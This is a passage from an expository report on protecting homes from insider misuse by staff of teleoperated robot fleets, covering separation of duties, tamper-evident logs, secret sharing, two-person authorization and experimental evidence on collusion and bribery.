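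People who change jobs can defeat the static form in a similar way. In Li and colleagues' example, Bob orders goods, loses the right to order, gains the right to authorize payments, and then pays for his own order, without ever holding both rights at once. In a robot fleet, an employee could open a bedroom to operators on Friday, join the operators on Monday and wait for a call from that home. A history of a single ticket would not reveal this, because the two steps belong to different tickets. The history should therefore cover all of a home's tickets. Anyone who changes a home's no-go zones could be ineligible for its calls for the next few months. This rule is easy to apply because the random draw can skip that person.

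Both forms still allow two people to conspire. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for each task at random, so that conspirators could succeed only by luck. If the example fleet's operators reviewed each other's sessions and chose their own reviewers, an operator could pick an accomplice every time. If reviewers were assigned at random, an operator with one accomplice among the other 39 would have a 1 in 39 chance of getting that person for a given session.

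### Dangerous pairs of duties

Running a robot fleet involves at least seven duties: opening tickets, assigning them, operating the robot, editing no-go zones, granting roles to staff, holding recordings and reviewing logs. Of the 21 possible pairs, the table lists the nine where holding both duties would most help one person misuse a robot or hide the misuse.

| Duties held by one person | What that person could do |
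|---|---|
| Opening tickets and operating | Invent calls from one home until the random draw picks them, which takes four tries on average with four free operators |
| Assigning tickets and operating | Take every call from a chosen home |
| Editing no-go zones and operating | Open the bedroom before a session and close it afterwards |
| Granting roles and operating | Give themselves any missing right for an hour, then remove it |
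| Holding recordings and operating | Delete the video of their own session, or watch the home again later |
| Reviewing logs and operating | Mark their own suspicious session as harmless |
| Granting roles and reviewing logs | Create a false account, use it and approve its log entries |
| Holding recordings and reviewing logs | Copy videos and ignore the entries that show it |
| Assigning tickets and holding recordings | Match each video to the home it came from |

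Six of the nine pairs of duties include operating the robot, so the simplest rule is to give operators no other duties. The other three pairs concern office staff who may never connect to a robot.

Some of these duties don't need an employee. Clark and Wilson wanted different people to confirm each step partly because computers normally had no sensors to check the real world. A home robot has sensors and can detect that it has dropped a glass, so it can open the ticket itself. A server can pick the operator at random, and the owner can edit the no-go zones. The company then has to separate only four duties among its own staff. However, whoever controls the software on the robot and the server can take over the duties assigned to those machines.

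### Checking that the rules enforce the split

Companies usually separate duties by forbidding anyone to hold certain pairs of roles. Li and colleagues studied how hard it is to tell whether a list of such rules actually keeps the duties separate. It is difficult because misuse depends on permissions, and several roles can include the same permission. Suppose the example fleet bars operators from the zone editor role. An engineer later adds zone editing to the field-support role so that technicians can set up robots in new homes. An operator who also has the field-support role can now allow the robot into a bedroom and drive it there without breaking any rule.

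A program can easily check whether one person currently holds every permission needed for a task by adding up each employee's permissions and comparing them with the list. Checking whether the exclusion rules would prevent this however the company assigned people to roles in future is much harder. Li and colleagues proved that even the simplest version of this problem is coNP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Anyone can quickly confirm a bad combination of roles once someone finds it, but proving that there is no such combination may require an enormous search.

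The number of roles matters most. A company with ten roles has 2^10, or 1,024, combinations that one person could hold, and a laptop can try them all almost instantly. With 60 roles there are 2^60, and a program that tried a million a second would need about 36,500 years. In practice, companies can use a much faster method. Li and colleagues show how to translate the problem into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs solve efficiently in most cases. Their proof concerns the worst cases, which a small robot company with a dozen roles is unlikely to meet. A large institution, such as the European bank they cite with about 1,300 roles, might.

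Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in next-generation access control, a newer model that grants access according to attributes of people and data. Checking its safety is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm was much faster than trying every possibility, but it came close to its worst case on realistic examples with mutually exclusive attributes.

A robot company can therefore keep the number of roles small and run the easy check every night, as well as whenever someone's role or a role's permissions change. The check has to count people rather than accounts, because an employee with two logins would otherwise count as two. The company could also allow each person only one role. Li and colleagues show that this enforces the split whenever exclusion rules can, although they consider it too restrictive for many organizations. The one-role limit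 fails only if a single role already includes all the permissions that are meant to be split, as an administrator's often does.

### Administrators and engineers

An operator in the example fleet can reach one home for ten minutes. An administrator who can grant roles and sign credentials may be able to reach all 1,000 and then delete the evidence. Engineers who install software on customers' robots can have as much power, because one update can remove the no-go check from the whole fleet. Administrators and engineers can therefore do more harm than operators, even though there are fewer of them and they may never enter a home as part of their work.

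A 2021 breach at Verkada, which sells security cameras to businesses, shows how much one administrator's login can expose. Intruders found the administrator's username and password online and used them to get in (Thomson, 2024, *Security biz Verkada to pay $3M penalty*). According to Security Magazine, the login gave access to more than 150,000 live cameras, as well as customers' addresses, audio recordings and WiFi credentials.

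Verkada says the intruder opened the cameras of only 97 of its 6,000 customers, SecurityWeek reports, but the login could have opened more. The number it could have opened is the better test of the company's controls, because those controls allowed access to all of them.

The US government sued Verkada in 2024 after a referral from the FTC. California Insider reports the allegation that the intruder saw into psychiatric hospitals, women's health clinics and prison cells, and that Verkada found out only because the intruder told the media. WilmerHale's *FTC Penalizes Cloud-Based Physical Security Company for Data Security and CAN-SPAM Violations* (2024) reports that the FTC also faulted the company for lacking role-based access controls and alerts about failed logins to administrators' accounts. Verkada rejected the allegations but settled, so they never went to trial. It paid a $2.95 million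 penalty for breaking rules on marketing emails. The National Law Review explains that the proposed order also required a security programme with outside audits.

Separation of duties could have limited what someone could access with the password, though it would not have kept the password off the internet. In the example fleet, one administrator could grant roles, a second could release robot software and a third could manage the logs, and none of them would need video from customers' homes. Granting roles and releasing software are especially important to keep separate, because one person who did both could forge a credential and remove the check on the robot that would reject it. A few actions, such as updating every robot, are risky enough to need joint approval as well.

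Under NIST's least-privilege controls, administrators should also use an ordinary account for ordinary work, so that someone who steals their email password does not gain access to the whole fleet.

### Stored footage

Controls on live sessions don't protect the recordings of those sessions. An employee can watch a recording without a call from the robot or the owner's permission, and the coloured lights on the robot stay off. If the example fleet recorded every session, it would add 100 hours of video a day, or 36,500 hours a year. Each operator would see about 900 of those hours live, but an engineer with access to the archive could search all 36,500, pause on a face and watch the same bedroom every evening.

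Under Tau's published rules, one operator watches the live feed, but supervisors, support staff, engineers and contractors can all access saved video. KTVU reports that customers cannot opt out of recording and that Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless a customer asks for it to be deleted. Tau keeps service records, which list what the robot cleaned and what went wrong, for seven years. It cannot remove data about a visit from a model already trained on it.

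Tau also stores every movement command that operators send, according to The Gadgeteer. Those records could help an investigator tell whether an operator deliberately pointed a wrist camera at a letter. They would be good evidence only if neither the operator nor the operator's manager could alter them. Tau's published rules, as the two outlets describe them, do not cover who can alter the records.

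Data labelers at Tesla have misused customers' footage. *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (Reuters, 2023) reported that groups of employees passed around customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Nine former employees described the sharing. One recalled a video of a naked man approaching a car, and others described crashes and scenes from people's garages and properties. Tesla had given the employees the recordings to label to train its software, so they didn't have to break in or connect to a moving car.

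Tesla had told customers that camera recordings remained anonymous, but seven former employees told Reuters that their software could show where a recording was made, which could reveal the owner's home. This case matches the last pair in the table above because the same people had both the pictures and the means to identify the household. Reuters relied on anonymous former employees and could not obtain the shared images, and Tesla didn't answer its detailed questions. The report is good evidence that several groups of staff shared images, but it doesn't show how many of Tesla's labellers took part.

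A robot company could instead divide the same work so that labellers see blurred clips under random IDs, while a separate system holds the list linking each ID to a home. An engineer who needs video of a fault would request it by ticket number, and someone outside the engineering team would release the clip. Labellers could still laugh at what they see, but they would find it harder to tell whose home it is.

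Keeping fewer recordings also helps. If the example fleet deleted recordings after 30 days, the archive would hold 3,000 hours instead of 36,500 at the end of the first year. According to Matic Robots' *Privacy Policy*, the company's home-cleaning robot processes everything itself, and the company collects video or audio only for support that the owner has explicitly authorized. If that is accurate, most of the footage an insider might want never reaches the company. A company that trains its software on footage from customers' homes can't easily adopt this policy.

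### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in *Protecting Our Customers - Standing Up to Extortionists* (2025) that criminals had bribed a small group of its overseas support agents, who copied customer data from the tools they used to answer support requests. Coinbase said the theft affected less than 1 percent of the customers who made transactions each month. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information about them.

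The agents took names, home addresses, phone numbers, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, images of identity documents, and account balances with transaction histories. They could not move money or access passwords or the private keys that control customers' cryptocurrency, so the criminals planned to contact customers, posing as Coinbase, and persuade them to hand over their funds.

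Here, separation of duties prevented direct theft but not the leak that made fraud possible. Keeping customer support away from payments evidently helped, because the criminals had to deceive each victim. But the company had left each customer's identity, address and wealth together on one screen, and that combination was valuable by itself. A robot company would make the same mistake if a support agent could see an owner's name and address next to footage of the living room and a calendar of booked sessions, because a burglar could bribe the agent for that information and wouldn't need control of a robot.

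Coinbase dismissed the agents and referred them to the police. It also announced a new support centre in the United States, tighter security and monitoring at all its sites, and extra identity checks on large withdrawals from affected accounts. It promised to repay customers the criminals had tricked into sending money. In a filing with the US financial regulator, it estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. It also said that its monitoring had caught staff opening data without a business need in the preceding months, and that it had dismissed them. The monitoring therefore detected some of the misuse, but not before data had left the company.

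Moving support to another country doesn't remove the temptation, though better pay and closer supervision may reduce it. Splitting the information would help more directly, though less than one might expect. Suppose a robot company has 50 support agents who can see addresses and 50 labellers who can see video, and each has a 1 percent chance of accepting a bribe. A criminal who approaches all 50 agents has about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one who accepts. If the criminal needs someone from each group and approaches all 100 people, the chance falls to about 16 percent. The chance that any particular agent and labeller would both accept is only one in ten thousand, but the criminal can keep asking. Every extra approach also gives an honest employee a chance to report it, so the company should make reporting easy and reward it.

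### Companies with too few people

A start-up may not have enough people to separate seven duties. At a company with a fleet as small as Tau's, the engineer who writes the software may also manage the accounts and read the logs. Nash and Poland examined a security device that many companies used to protect financial transactions. It separated the manager who chose each day's authorizing officers from the officers themselves, but Simon and Zurko note that its documentation allowed small companies to combine the two jobs.

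Three people are enough to separate the nine dangerous pairs of duties in the table. One operates the robots. A second grants roles, holds recordings and edits no-go zones. A third reviews logs, assigns tickets and opens any tickets that the company initiates. Two people would not be enough, because operating robots, granting roles and reviewing logs all conflict with one another. The arrangement is fragile, since someone has to cover when one of the three is on holiday, and the second and third people could still do harm together. But almost any company that sends robots into homes could adopt it.

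The third person can work outside the company. When the fleet is small, outside review takes little time. Tau's nearly 100 cleanings between late July and the end of October 2026 average about seven a week. At ten minutes each, an outside reviewer could check the log of every visit in under an hour and a half a week. The reviewer would need to see who connected, when and why, but would rarely need the video. The reviewer should not have the video by default, because that access would make them another insider. An annual audit is a weaker substitute, because the auditor mostly checks whether the rules exist and may look at only a few sessions.

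An outside reviewer is no use if an administrator can edit the log first. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible by linking each entry to the one before. The system calculates a short fingerprint for each entry, hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁), where eₙ is the text of the entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a hash function, whose output changes completely if one character of the input changes. If an administrator deletes the record of a session, the stored fingerprints of all later entries no longer match the recalculated ones.

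The administrator could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the company has to send the latest one to the outside reviewer regularly, for example every hour. Nobody can then rewrite entries more than an hour old without the reviewer noticing. This doesn't reveal a session that the system never recorded, or a false reason that someone entered at the time. The robot should therefore write and sign its own entry for every connection and number the entries in order, so that a missing session leaves a gap. An engineer who controls the robot's software could defeat this, which is another reason to have different people control software releases and log storage.

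Owners can also read the log. Verkada says that its customers can see who has accessed their data, including the company's own support staff. Owners can judge some entries well because they know, for example, whether anyone at home asked for help on Sunday night. In the example fleet, each owner would have about one new entry a day to check, compared with a thousand for a single reviewer. Many owners will stop looking after the first week, so the company should message them when someone opens a recording or connects without a matching call. Routine entries should stay in the log for owners who want to read them.

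The owner's log should list access by company staff and nothing about the residents. If it recorded when people came home, or included pictures, a controlling partner could use it to track everyone else in the house.

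## Two-person authorization: its forms and the rooms or actions it suits

Two-person authorization is meant for single steps that can do serious harm, such as opening a closed bedroom to operators or exporting a month of video. Such steps remain even when a company separates its duties well.

The current edition of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which also includes least privilege, lists two-person authorization as AC-3(2), "dual authorization". An organization chooses which commands it considers sensitive, and its systems run them only after two authorized people approve. The control is meant to reduce the risk from insiders. NIST also suggests rotating the duty so that any two people have less time to collude.

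In the previous edition of its guidance, NIST said that organizations "do not require" dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response, in wording reproduced by Tenable, a security software company. In the current edition, NIST asks them only to consider the risk of using it in such cases. The reason for the exception is that a second approval can take time to obtain, according to STIG Viewer (2013), a site that publishes security requirements for US military systems. The older wording is the safer guide for a home robot, because nobody should have to find a second approver before responding to a kitchen fire.

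### Vaults, missiles and cipher keys

The strictest rules for two-person control come from the US military, but the practice is older. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, traces it to at least 1855, when a railway company carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two different locks. Thieves stole some of the gold by copying both keys. An employee gave them a wax impression of one key, and their leader made an impression of the other, which a railway worker kept in an unlocked cupboard.

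The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets up "no-lone zones" around nuclear weapons, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Each must know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, and step in to stop it. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* adds that, besides having the technical knowledge, both people must be in a position to detect the error.

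Cipher keys, which let armed forces read their own encrypted messages, come under similar rules. *Two-Person Integrity*, a US Navy training text, requires two people to be present whenever anyone handles the keys. The container must have two combination locks, and no one may hold both combinations. A Navy veteran, commenting on a blog post by Schneier (2005), recalled that two-person control of cipher material followed the arrest of the spy John Walker and became a "scheduling nightmare". This is one person's memory, but it is plausible because two people must be available each time the keys are handled.

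NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization* keeps the military's requirement that each person be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures. A robot company's receptionist who can click "approve" but can't detect such procedures would not count as the second person. The glossary defines *two-person control* more strictly, as continuous surveillance by at least two people, although AC-3(2) treats the two terms as synonyms. A robot company that advertises two-person control could therefore mean anything from a single approval before a session to continuous surveillance.

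### Four forms on a robot

A robot company can involve the second person before a session, during it, at a single command, or in unlocking stored data.

In one form of two-person authorization, a second employee reads the ticket and the requested scope before the session, and the authorization server issues the credential only if that person approves. This can stop an operator who invents a reason for access, or who requests the bedroom when the ticket is about broken glass in the kitchen. It cannot stop misuse during the session, because the approver does not see the session. The US Air Force recognizes this limit by not letting someone who controls entry to a no-lone zone count as the second person for the team inside.

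In **live watching with a stop button**, the second person follows the session and can halt the robot. This works against misuse that takes a while, such as driving down the hallway towards a bedroom, but is less effective against quick acts. If the robot's hand moves at half a metre a second and the watcher needs one second to notice and react, the hand travels half a metre before it stops, far enough to knock a cup off a worktop. A watcher who sees only the robot's side of the session also won't notice the operator photographing the screen with a phone.

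One form of two-person authorization requires both people to act. The best-known example is the American missile silo. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that launch requires two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both. On a home robot, the command to open the front door could need signatures from two people on two devices, and the robot would check that both had signed the same command. Nothing happens until the second person acts, so nobody has to react in time to stop a command.

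Joint action suits one-off commands. A moving arm may receive 20 commands a second, too many for anyone to consider individually. For continuous movement, each person could instead hold down a button, and the robot would move only while both buttons were pressed. The second person would then have to watch the movement too.

The second signature must also require something the first person doesn't have. Pedersen quotes a 1904 complaint by a committee of American bankers that safe-deposit attendants handled both keys, sometimes with the customer out of sight. A supervisor makes the same mistake by leaving a hardware key plugged in so that operators don't have to wait.

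With a **split key**, the company encrypts stored data and divides the key among several people, so that none of them can read the data alone. This protects recordings, but not live sessions, even from an administrator who controls the storage. An approval rule in ordinary software, by contrast, fails if the administrator can switch it off.

None of these forms reliably withstands coercion. In the Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow in 1983, an insider identified the two guards who each knew part of the vault combination, and the robbers threatened to set them on fire. In Belfast in 2004, robbers seized the families of two Northern Bank officials who held vault keys, and left with £26.5 million. Criminals would seldom go that far for robot footage, but the cases show the danger of letting outsiders learn who the two people are. If a system picks the second person at random just before the action,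 criminals can't know in advance whom to threaten for the second approval.

### Splitting a key between three people

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. The example fleet could divide the key to its video archive this way, so that any two of three people can open it: the head of privacy, the head of security and an outside reviewer.

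Let the key be 42. A real key is a far larger number, but the method is the same. A computer picks a random slope, say 30, and uses the straight line

q(x) = 42 + 30x.

At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line's values are 72, 102 and 132. The arithmetic wraps around at the prime number 97, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, so the values become 72, 5 and 35. Each person receives one value, and the computer erases the key and the slope.

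Two points determine a line, so the first two people can recover the key by combining their pieces. Going from 72 to 5 means adding 30, since 102 wraps around to 5, and one step back from 72 is 42, the key. The person who holds only 72 learns nothing about the key, because all 97 possible keys fit that piece and are equally likely. A key of 10 would fit with a slope of 62, for example, and a key of 11 with a slope of 61. To require three people instead of two, the computer would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

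A two-of-three split still works if one person is on holiday or loses a piece. If there were only two people and both had to agree, either could block every request by not answering, and Shamir warned that such vetoes can paralyse a group. The company can also issue new pieces without changing the key, by drawing another line through the same starting point. It should do this whenever a holder leaves, because old pieces don't combine with new ones. Shamir described giving a company's president enough pieces to act alone, but a robot company should not do this for its chief executive.

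A split key is most vulnerable when two people combine their pieces, because the whole key then exists. In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, the signing device assembles a temporary copy of the key and later destroys it. A video archive could work the same way, using a device that releases only the clip the two people approved. If the device showed them the key, either person could later use it alone to open everything it protected.

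### Google's multi-party authorization

Google applies two-person authorization to its own engineers under the name multi-party authorization. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, gives several reasons for it. A second person may catch a mistyped command. A dishonest employee risks dismissal by asking a colleague for approval, and an outside attacker has to compromise or deceive two people instead of one. Permanent records of the approvals help later investigations, and customers may be more comfortable knowing that no employee can make a change alone.

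The chapter distinguishes broad approvals from narrow ones. A broad approval might let an engineer join a group that has access to live systems, which helps with unforeseen problems. Monzo (2023), a British bank, describes a version in which two engineers temporarily raise their privileges together to make an urgent change that no automated process covers. A narrow approval covers one defined action, so the second person can be much surer what they are agreeing to. IT Brew's *Google offers multi-party approval option for vault-like admin actions* (2024) describes a narrow version that Google sells to business customers, in which a second administrator has to approve selected actions such as turning off multi-factor authentication.

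Approving "let operator 27 into home 614" grants broad access. A narrower request, such as "let robot 614 enter the bathroom once before 14:12 to pick up a fallen towel rail", gives the approver specific details to question.

Barrett and colleagues also warn that social pressure may keep an engineer from refusing a manager or somebody standing beside the desk. They write that the system has little value if nobody can refuse, and suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards or having someone independent audit some or all of the approvals. The example fleet could reduce the pressure by choosing each approver at random and hiding the requester's name.

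A second weakness is that if both people use computers the company manages centrally, an intruder who takes over those computers can make a request on one and approve it on another. Google's remedy is to have the requester confirm risky actions on a specially secured phone. This stops the intruder but not a malicious operator, who can confirm their own request, so the chapter recommends using the phone and the second person together. Google's own engineers wrote the chapter, and it gives no figures on how many bad requests the second person has stopped.

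### Which actions deserve a second person

Barrett and colleagues advise against protecting all access equally, because every control takes time. A robot company can use four tests to help decide where requiring a second person is worth the delay.

- Severity: would misuse or a mistake cause serious harm?
- Irreversibility: would the harm remain after the company noticed it?
- Rarity: does the action happen seldom enough for the second person to keep paying attention?
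- Judgement: can the second person tell, from what they can see, whether the action is right?

An action should require two-person authorization only if it passes all four tests and can wait. If it fails the rarity test, people learn to approve requests without reading them. If it fails the judgement test, the second approval adds delay and lets each person assume that the other has checked. The table applies the tests to seven actions, with another employee as the possible second person.

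| Action | Severe? | Irreversible? | Rare? | Can a second employee judge it? | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a bathroom | If someone is inside | Yes | Not where the robot cleans it | No | A resident confirms that it is empty |
| Lifting a frail resident | Yes | Yes | In most homes | With training | Operator and trained colleague both hold a button |
| Handling medicines | Yes | Once swallowed | No, often daily | Only with training and the prescription | Outside the normal scope |
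| Opening the front door | Yes | Yes | Not with regular deliveries | No | Operator and a resident both act |
| Switching on a microphone | Sometimes | Yes | If it is normally off | Partly | A physical switch in the home |
| Removing a no-go zone | Yes | What operators then see is | Yes | Partly | Owner and the room's user both act |
| Exporting video | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Split key |

A resident is better able than a second employee in an office to approve entry to the bathroom, because the resident can know whether anyone is in the shower. If the robot has to enter while somebody is inside, the reason is probably a fall, and waiting for approval could then do more harm than the intrusion.

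A 30-kilogram robot like NEO would probably tip over if it tried to lift an adult, so lifting people is a job for heavier care robots. Two trained people can usefully watch different things during a lift, such as the robot's grip and the resident's posture. But if the robot freezes when one of them releases the button, it may leave the resident hanging in the air. The robot should instead lower the resident slowly to the nearest support when either person releases the button or the connection is lost.

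A second person can't judge whether a medicine is the right one unless they know the prescription, since two operators looking at a white tablet know little more than one. A company that wants to offer medicine delivery could have a pharmacist fill a locked dispenser in advance, so that the robot carries the day's compartment and the operator never chooses a pill. Tau avoids the problem by declining jobs that involve medication.

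The robot should open the front door only if a resident confirms, either on a phone or at the door. A second operator would see the same man in a courier's jacket as the first, but a resident knows whether to expect a parcel and would recognize a violent former partner. If nobody answers, the robot should keep the door closed and leave the parcel outside.

An operator needs a reason to turn on the robot's microphone, and a second employee could check that reason against the ticket without listening. But a microphone switch on the robot protects privacy better, because the people in the room know what they are about to discuss.

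Owners rarely remove a no-go zone. If each owner in the example fleet did so once a year, there would be fewer than three removals a day. Removing a zone is more serious than allowing a single entry, because it opens the room to every later session. An employee can call the owner back to confirm the request, but can't tell whether the person who sleeps there agrees, so whoever uses the room should give the second approval. If the owner lives alone, the system could message the owner's phone and wait a day before making the change, so that someone who briefly borrowed the phone couldn't give operators immediate access to the bedroom.

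Two-person authorization is best suited to exporting video. The request briefly states the clip, its length, the recipient and the fault under investigation. A reviewer outside the requester's team can see that a two-hour recording is too much for a six-second fall, and can refuse the request without watching any of it. Waiting for approval also doesn't delay help for someone who has fallen.

A second employee is therefore the natural choice for only two of the seven actions, exports and lifts. For actions involving the front door, the bathroom, the microphone and the no-go zone, someone in the home knows more than any employee would.

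### What a second person is worth

Suppose 1 percent of operators would misuse access, the second person comes at random from the same workforce, and an honest second person notices misuse half the time. Misuse succeeds if the operator is dishonest and the second person either joins in or fails to notice:

0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.00505, or about 0.5 percent.

In 10,000 pairings, 100 would include a dishonest operator. Of those 100, one would have a dishonest partner and about 50 would have an honest partner who missed the misconduct. Two-person authorization therefore cuts the risk by about half, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from inattentive partners.

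| Honest second person notices | Misuse succeeds | Misuse succeeds if nobody ever colludes | Average successes before the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 1% | No limit |
| 50% of the time | 0.505% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 90% of the time | 0.109% | 0.1% | 0.12 |
| 99% of the time | 0.020% | 0.01% | 0.02 |

If honest people notice half the time, preventing all collusion would lower the risk only from 0.505 to 0.5 percent. Raising that rate to 90 percent would lower the risk to 0.109 percent. Collusion becomes a large share of the risk only when nearly everyone is paying attention.

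The last column shows how two-person authorization limits repeated misuse, a benefit the single calculation leaves out. A dishonest operator who works alone can repeat the misuse for years, as the ADT technician did. If the operator were paired with a new person each time and dismissed at the first detection, they would succeed about once on average before being caught, even if honest partners noticed only half the time.

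These results depend on random pairing, because the risk would return to the full 1 percent if operators could choose an accomplice. The company also needs to know how attentive its people are, since the 50 percent is only an assumption. Experiments on paired checking give some idea of how realistic it is. A company could measure its own rate by adding staged requests to the queue, such as an export with no fault to justify it, and counting how many people approve them.

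### A second stranger in the bedroom

A second person who watches the live video is a second stranger looking into the home. A resident who has reluctantly accepted one operator in her bedroom may find two worse, whatever the second one is there for. NIST similarly notes that monitoring user accounts can itself create privacy risks by revealing previously unknown information about people. The US Air Force requires two people for any operation on a nuclear weapon, but the same safety rules also keep the total number of people to the minimum the work allows.

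The calculation above misses this objection because it treats the second person only as a guard. Suppose 1 percent of watchers would also photograph their screens, and nobody is watching the watchers. If the watcher notices half of the operator's misuse, the chance that at least one of the two misuses the pictures is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.01495, or about 1.5 percent.

It was 1 percent with one operator alone. A perfectly attentive watcher could only bring it back to 1 percent, because the watcher could still misuse the pictures. Giving a second person full video can therefore reduce misuse of the robot's arms but, on these assumptions, not misuse of the pictures.

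One reply is to show the watcher the operator's commands and a simplified drawing of the room instead of video. The drawing would contain the walls, the furniture, the robot's arms and plain outlines of people. The watcher could still see the hand reaching for a drawer outside the scope, or the robot standing still for 40 seconds with its camera pointed at somebody in bed. The watcher would have no image of a face or body to photograph, which would remove most of the added risk.

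The drawing can hide misuse. A tea towel and a bank statement may both appear as a flat object in the robot's hand, and if the robot's software labels the bank statement as a towel, the watcher will believe it. The company could test this by staging a hundred sessions with actors in a model home, some with misuse, and comparing how often watchers noticed it in the drawing and in full video. If the drawing revealed nearly as much, there would be little reason to show the video. Software could also compare commands with the scope and call a person only when something didn't fit, which would spare the watcher hours of routine sessions.

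Another option is for a supervisor in the operators' room to watch the operators instead of the home. If the screens have filters that block the view from the side, the supervisor can see an operator raise a phone without seeing the screens. This is possible at Tau because its operators already work on site. The supervisor would not know what the robot was doing, so this would supplement the drawing rather than replace it.

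The US Air Force also limits how much people must watch each other. When more than two people maintain two-person control, one may use a lavatory inside a no-lone zone unobserved, as long as nothing in it gives access to the weapon. The purpose of watching is to prevent harm, so a robot company could likewise show its second person only what they need to prevent the harm in question.

Lifting a frail resident is the hardest case for this approach. An outline may show that her knees are bending the wrong way, but not that she is wincing. If the trained colleague needs to see her face to lift her safely, the video benefits the resident as well as the company, and the colleague should have it only during the lift. The company can ask her before any fall whether she accepts a second person seeing her for that purpose.

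## Evidence on whether a second person prevents misuse and error

Two-person authorization works only if four premises about the second person are true.

- Independence: they make up their own mind and gain nothing from the first person's misconduct.
- Attention: they look properly at what they approve.
- Judgement: they can tell from what they see whether the action is right.
- Willingness: they object when it is wrong, even if objecting is awkward or costs them something.

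If any of these premises is false, a dishonest operator may get a second signature as easily as the first. Researchers have tested them mostly in bribery games, dice games and hospital wards.

### Two officials and one bribe

Companies and governments often call a two-person requirement the four-eyes principle and recommend it as a safeguard against corruption. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich, using a bribery game similar to the one Abbink used to study staff rotation. An official who accepted a bribe could then do the briber a favour that earned the briber 16 units of the game's money, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. In most sessions the public loss fell on four other participants, and in two it reduced a donation to a medical charity. The same players stayed together for ten rounds.

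In some sessions, one official decided alone. In others, two officials decided together, and either could veto the deal. The pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and the honest option took effect if they had not agreed by then.

Single officials completed the corrupt deal 25 percent of the time. Pairs did so 47 percent of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42 percent when they had to split it. If two officials each had a 25 percent chance of agreeing to a deal and decided independently, both would agree only about 6 percent of the time.

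The officials' initial choices help explain the difference. Pairs initially disagreed about the favour in 32 percent of cases with full bribes and 39 percent with split bribes. A firm veto would have stopped all of these deals, but 73 percent of them went ahead with full bribes and 53 percent with split bribes. Both officials favoured the deal from the start in only 24 percent of all cases with full bribes and 22 percent with split bribes, so pairs would have been about as corrupt as single officials if their initial choices had been final.

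The officials' messages show how some of them changed their minds. Of 132 statements, 56 percent discussed how to keep or increase the bribes, while 12 percent mentioned the harm to others. When someone raised the harm, an argument for profit usually followed in the same conversation, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

A robot company can avoid this by treating the approver's first refusal as final. If an operator asks to enter a bedroom and the approver says no, the system should close the request before the operator can argue. An operator with new information could make a new request, which would go to a different approver, who would also see the earlier refusal.

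### Whether the two people can talk

Experiments on the four-eyes principle have produced conflicting results, possibly because some let the two people talk to each other. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student seminar paper at the University of Passau, Horten (2018) compared pairs of officials who could chat for 30 seconds with pairs who could not. The 177 participants played in groups of one firm and two officials, and changed groups after each of five rounds. A bribe succeeded only if both officials accepted it.

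Without chat, officials accepted half of the bribes they were offered, and both accepted 25 percent of the time, the rate expected if they decided independently. With chat, individual officials accepted 52 percent, but both accepted 41 percent of the time. Chat therefore mainly helped officials give the same answer and did little to make them more willing to take bribes. This result is consistent with Schickora's, but the experiment is weak evidence by itself, because participants earned snacks instead of money and the harm to society consisted of the experimenter tearing up a sheet of paper.

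Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two bribers to agree before paying a bribe. Horten notes that the two could not communicate. Adding the second briber made no difference when participants played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Of the four bribery experiments, this one is the most favourable to two-person authorization, but it studied people who offer bribes, and an operator is more likely to receive them.

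Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) found in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering bribes and when taking them. According to Horten, each group had three members, who could talk and had to agree on one decision. The study's dataset, Li, Bühren and Frank's *Converted data* (2015), covers 504 students at universities in Kassel, Germany, and Nankai, China, so Schickora's result was not limited to one laboratory.

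For a robot company, the safest reading is that the operator and the approver should not be able to contact each other before the approver answers. This is easy when approval comes before the session, because the approver needs only the ticket and the requested scope. It is harder during a lift, when two people have to coordinate the robot's movements. They could speak over a recorded line, and pairing them at random would leave them no time to collude beforehand.

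### Shared profit

In the experiments by Schickora and Horten, the second official also profited from the bribe. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) varied the second person's profit in a dice game in Germany. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second player saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported the result. In the main version, both earned the reported number in euros if the two reports matched, and nothing otherwise. Each pair played 20 rounds, and nobody else could check the rolls.

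Honest players' dice would match one time in six on average. The researchers compared 20 pairs under each payment rule with 36 people who rolled both dice themselves.

| Who reported | What the second player earned | Matches reported |
|---|---|---|
| Honest players, in theory | Not relevant | 16.7% |
| Pairs | The matching number in euros | 81.5% |
| Pairs | €6 for any match | 76.5% |
| Pairs | €1 for any match | 61% |
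| Pairs | €1 whether or not the numbers matched | 41.5% |
| One person rolling both dice | The matching number in euros | 55% |

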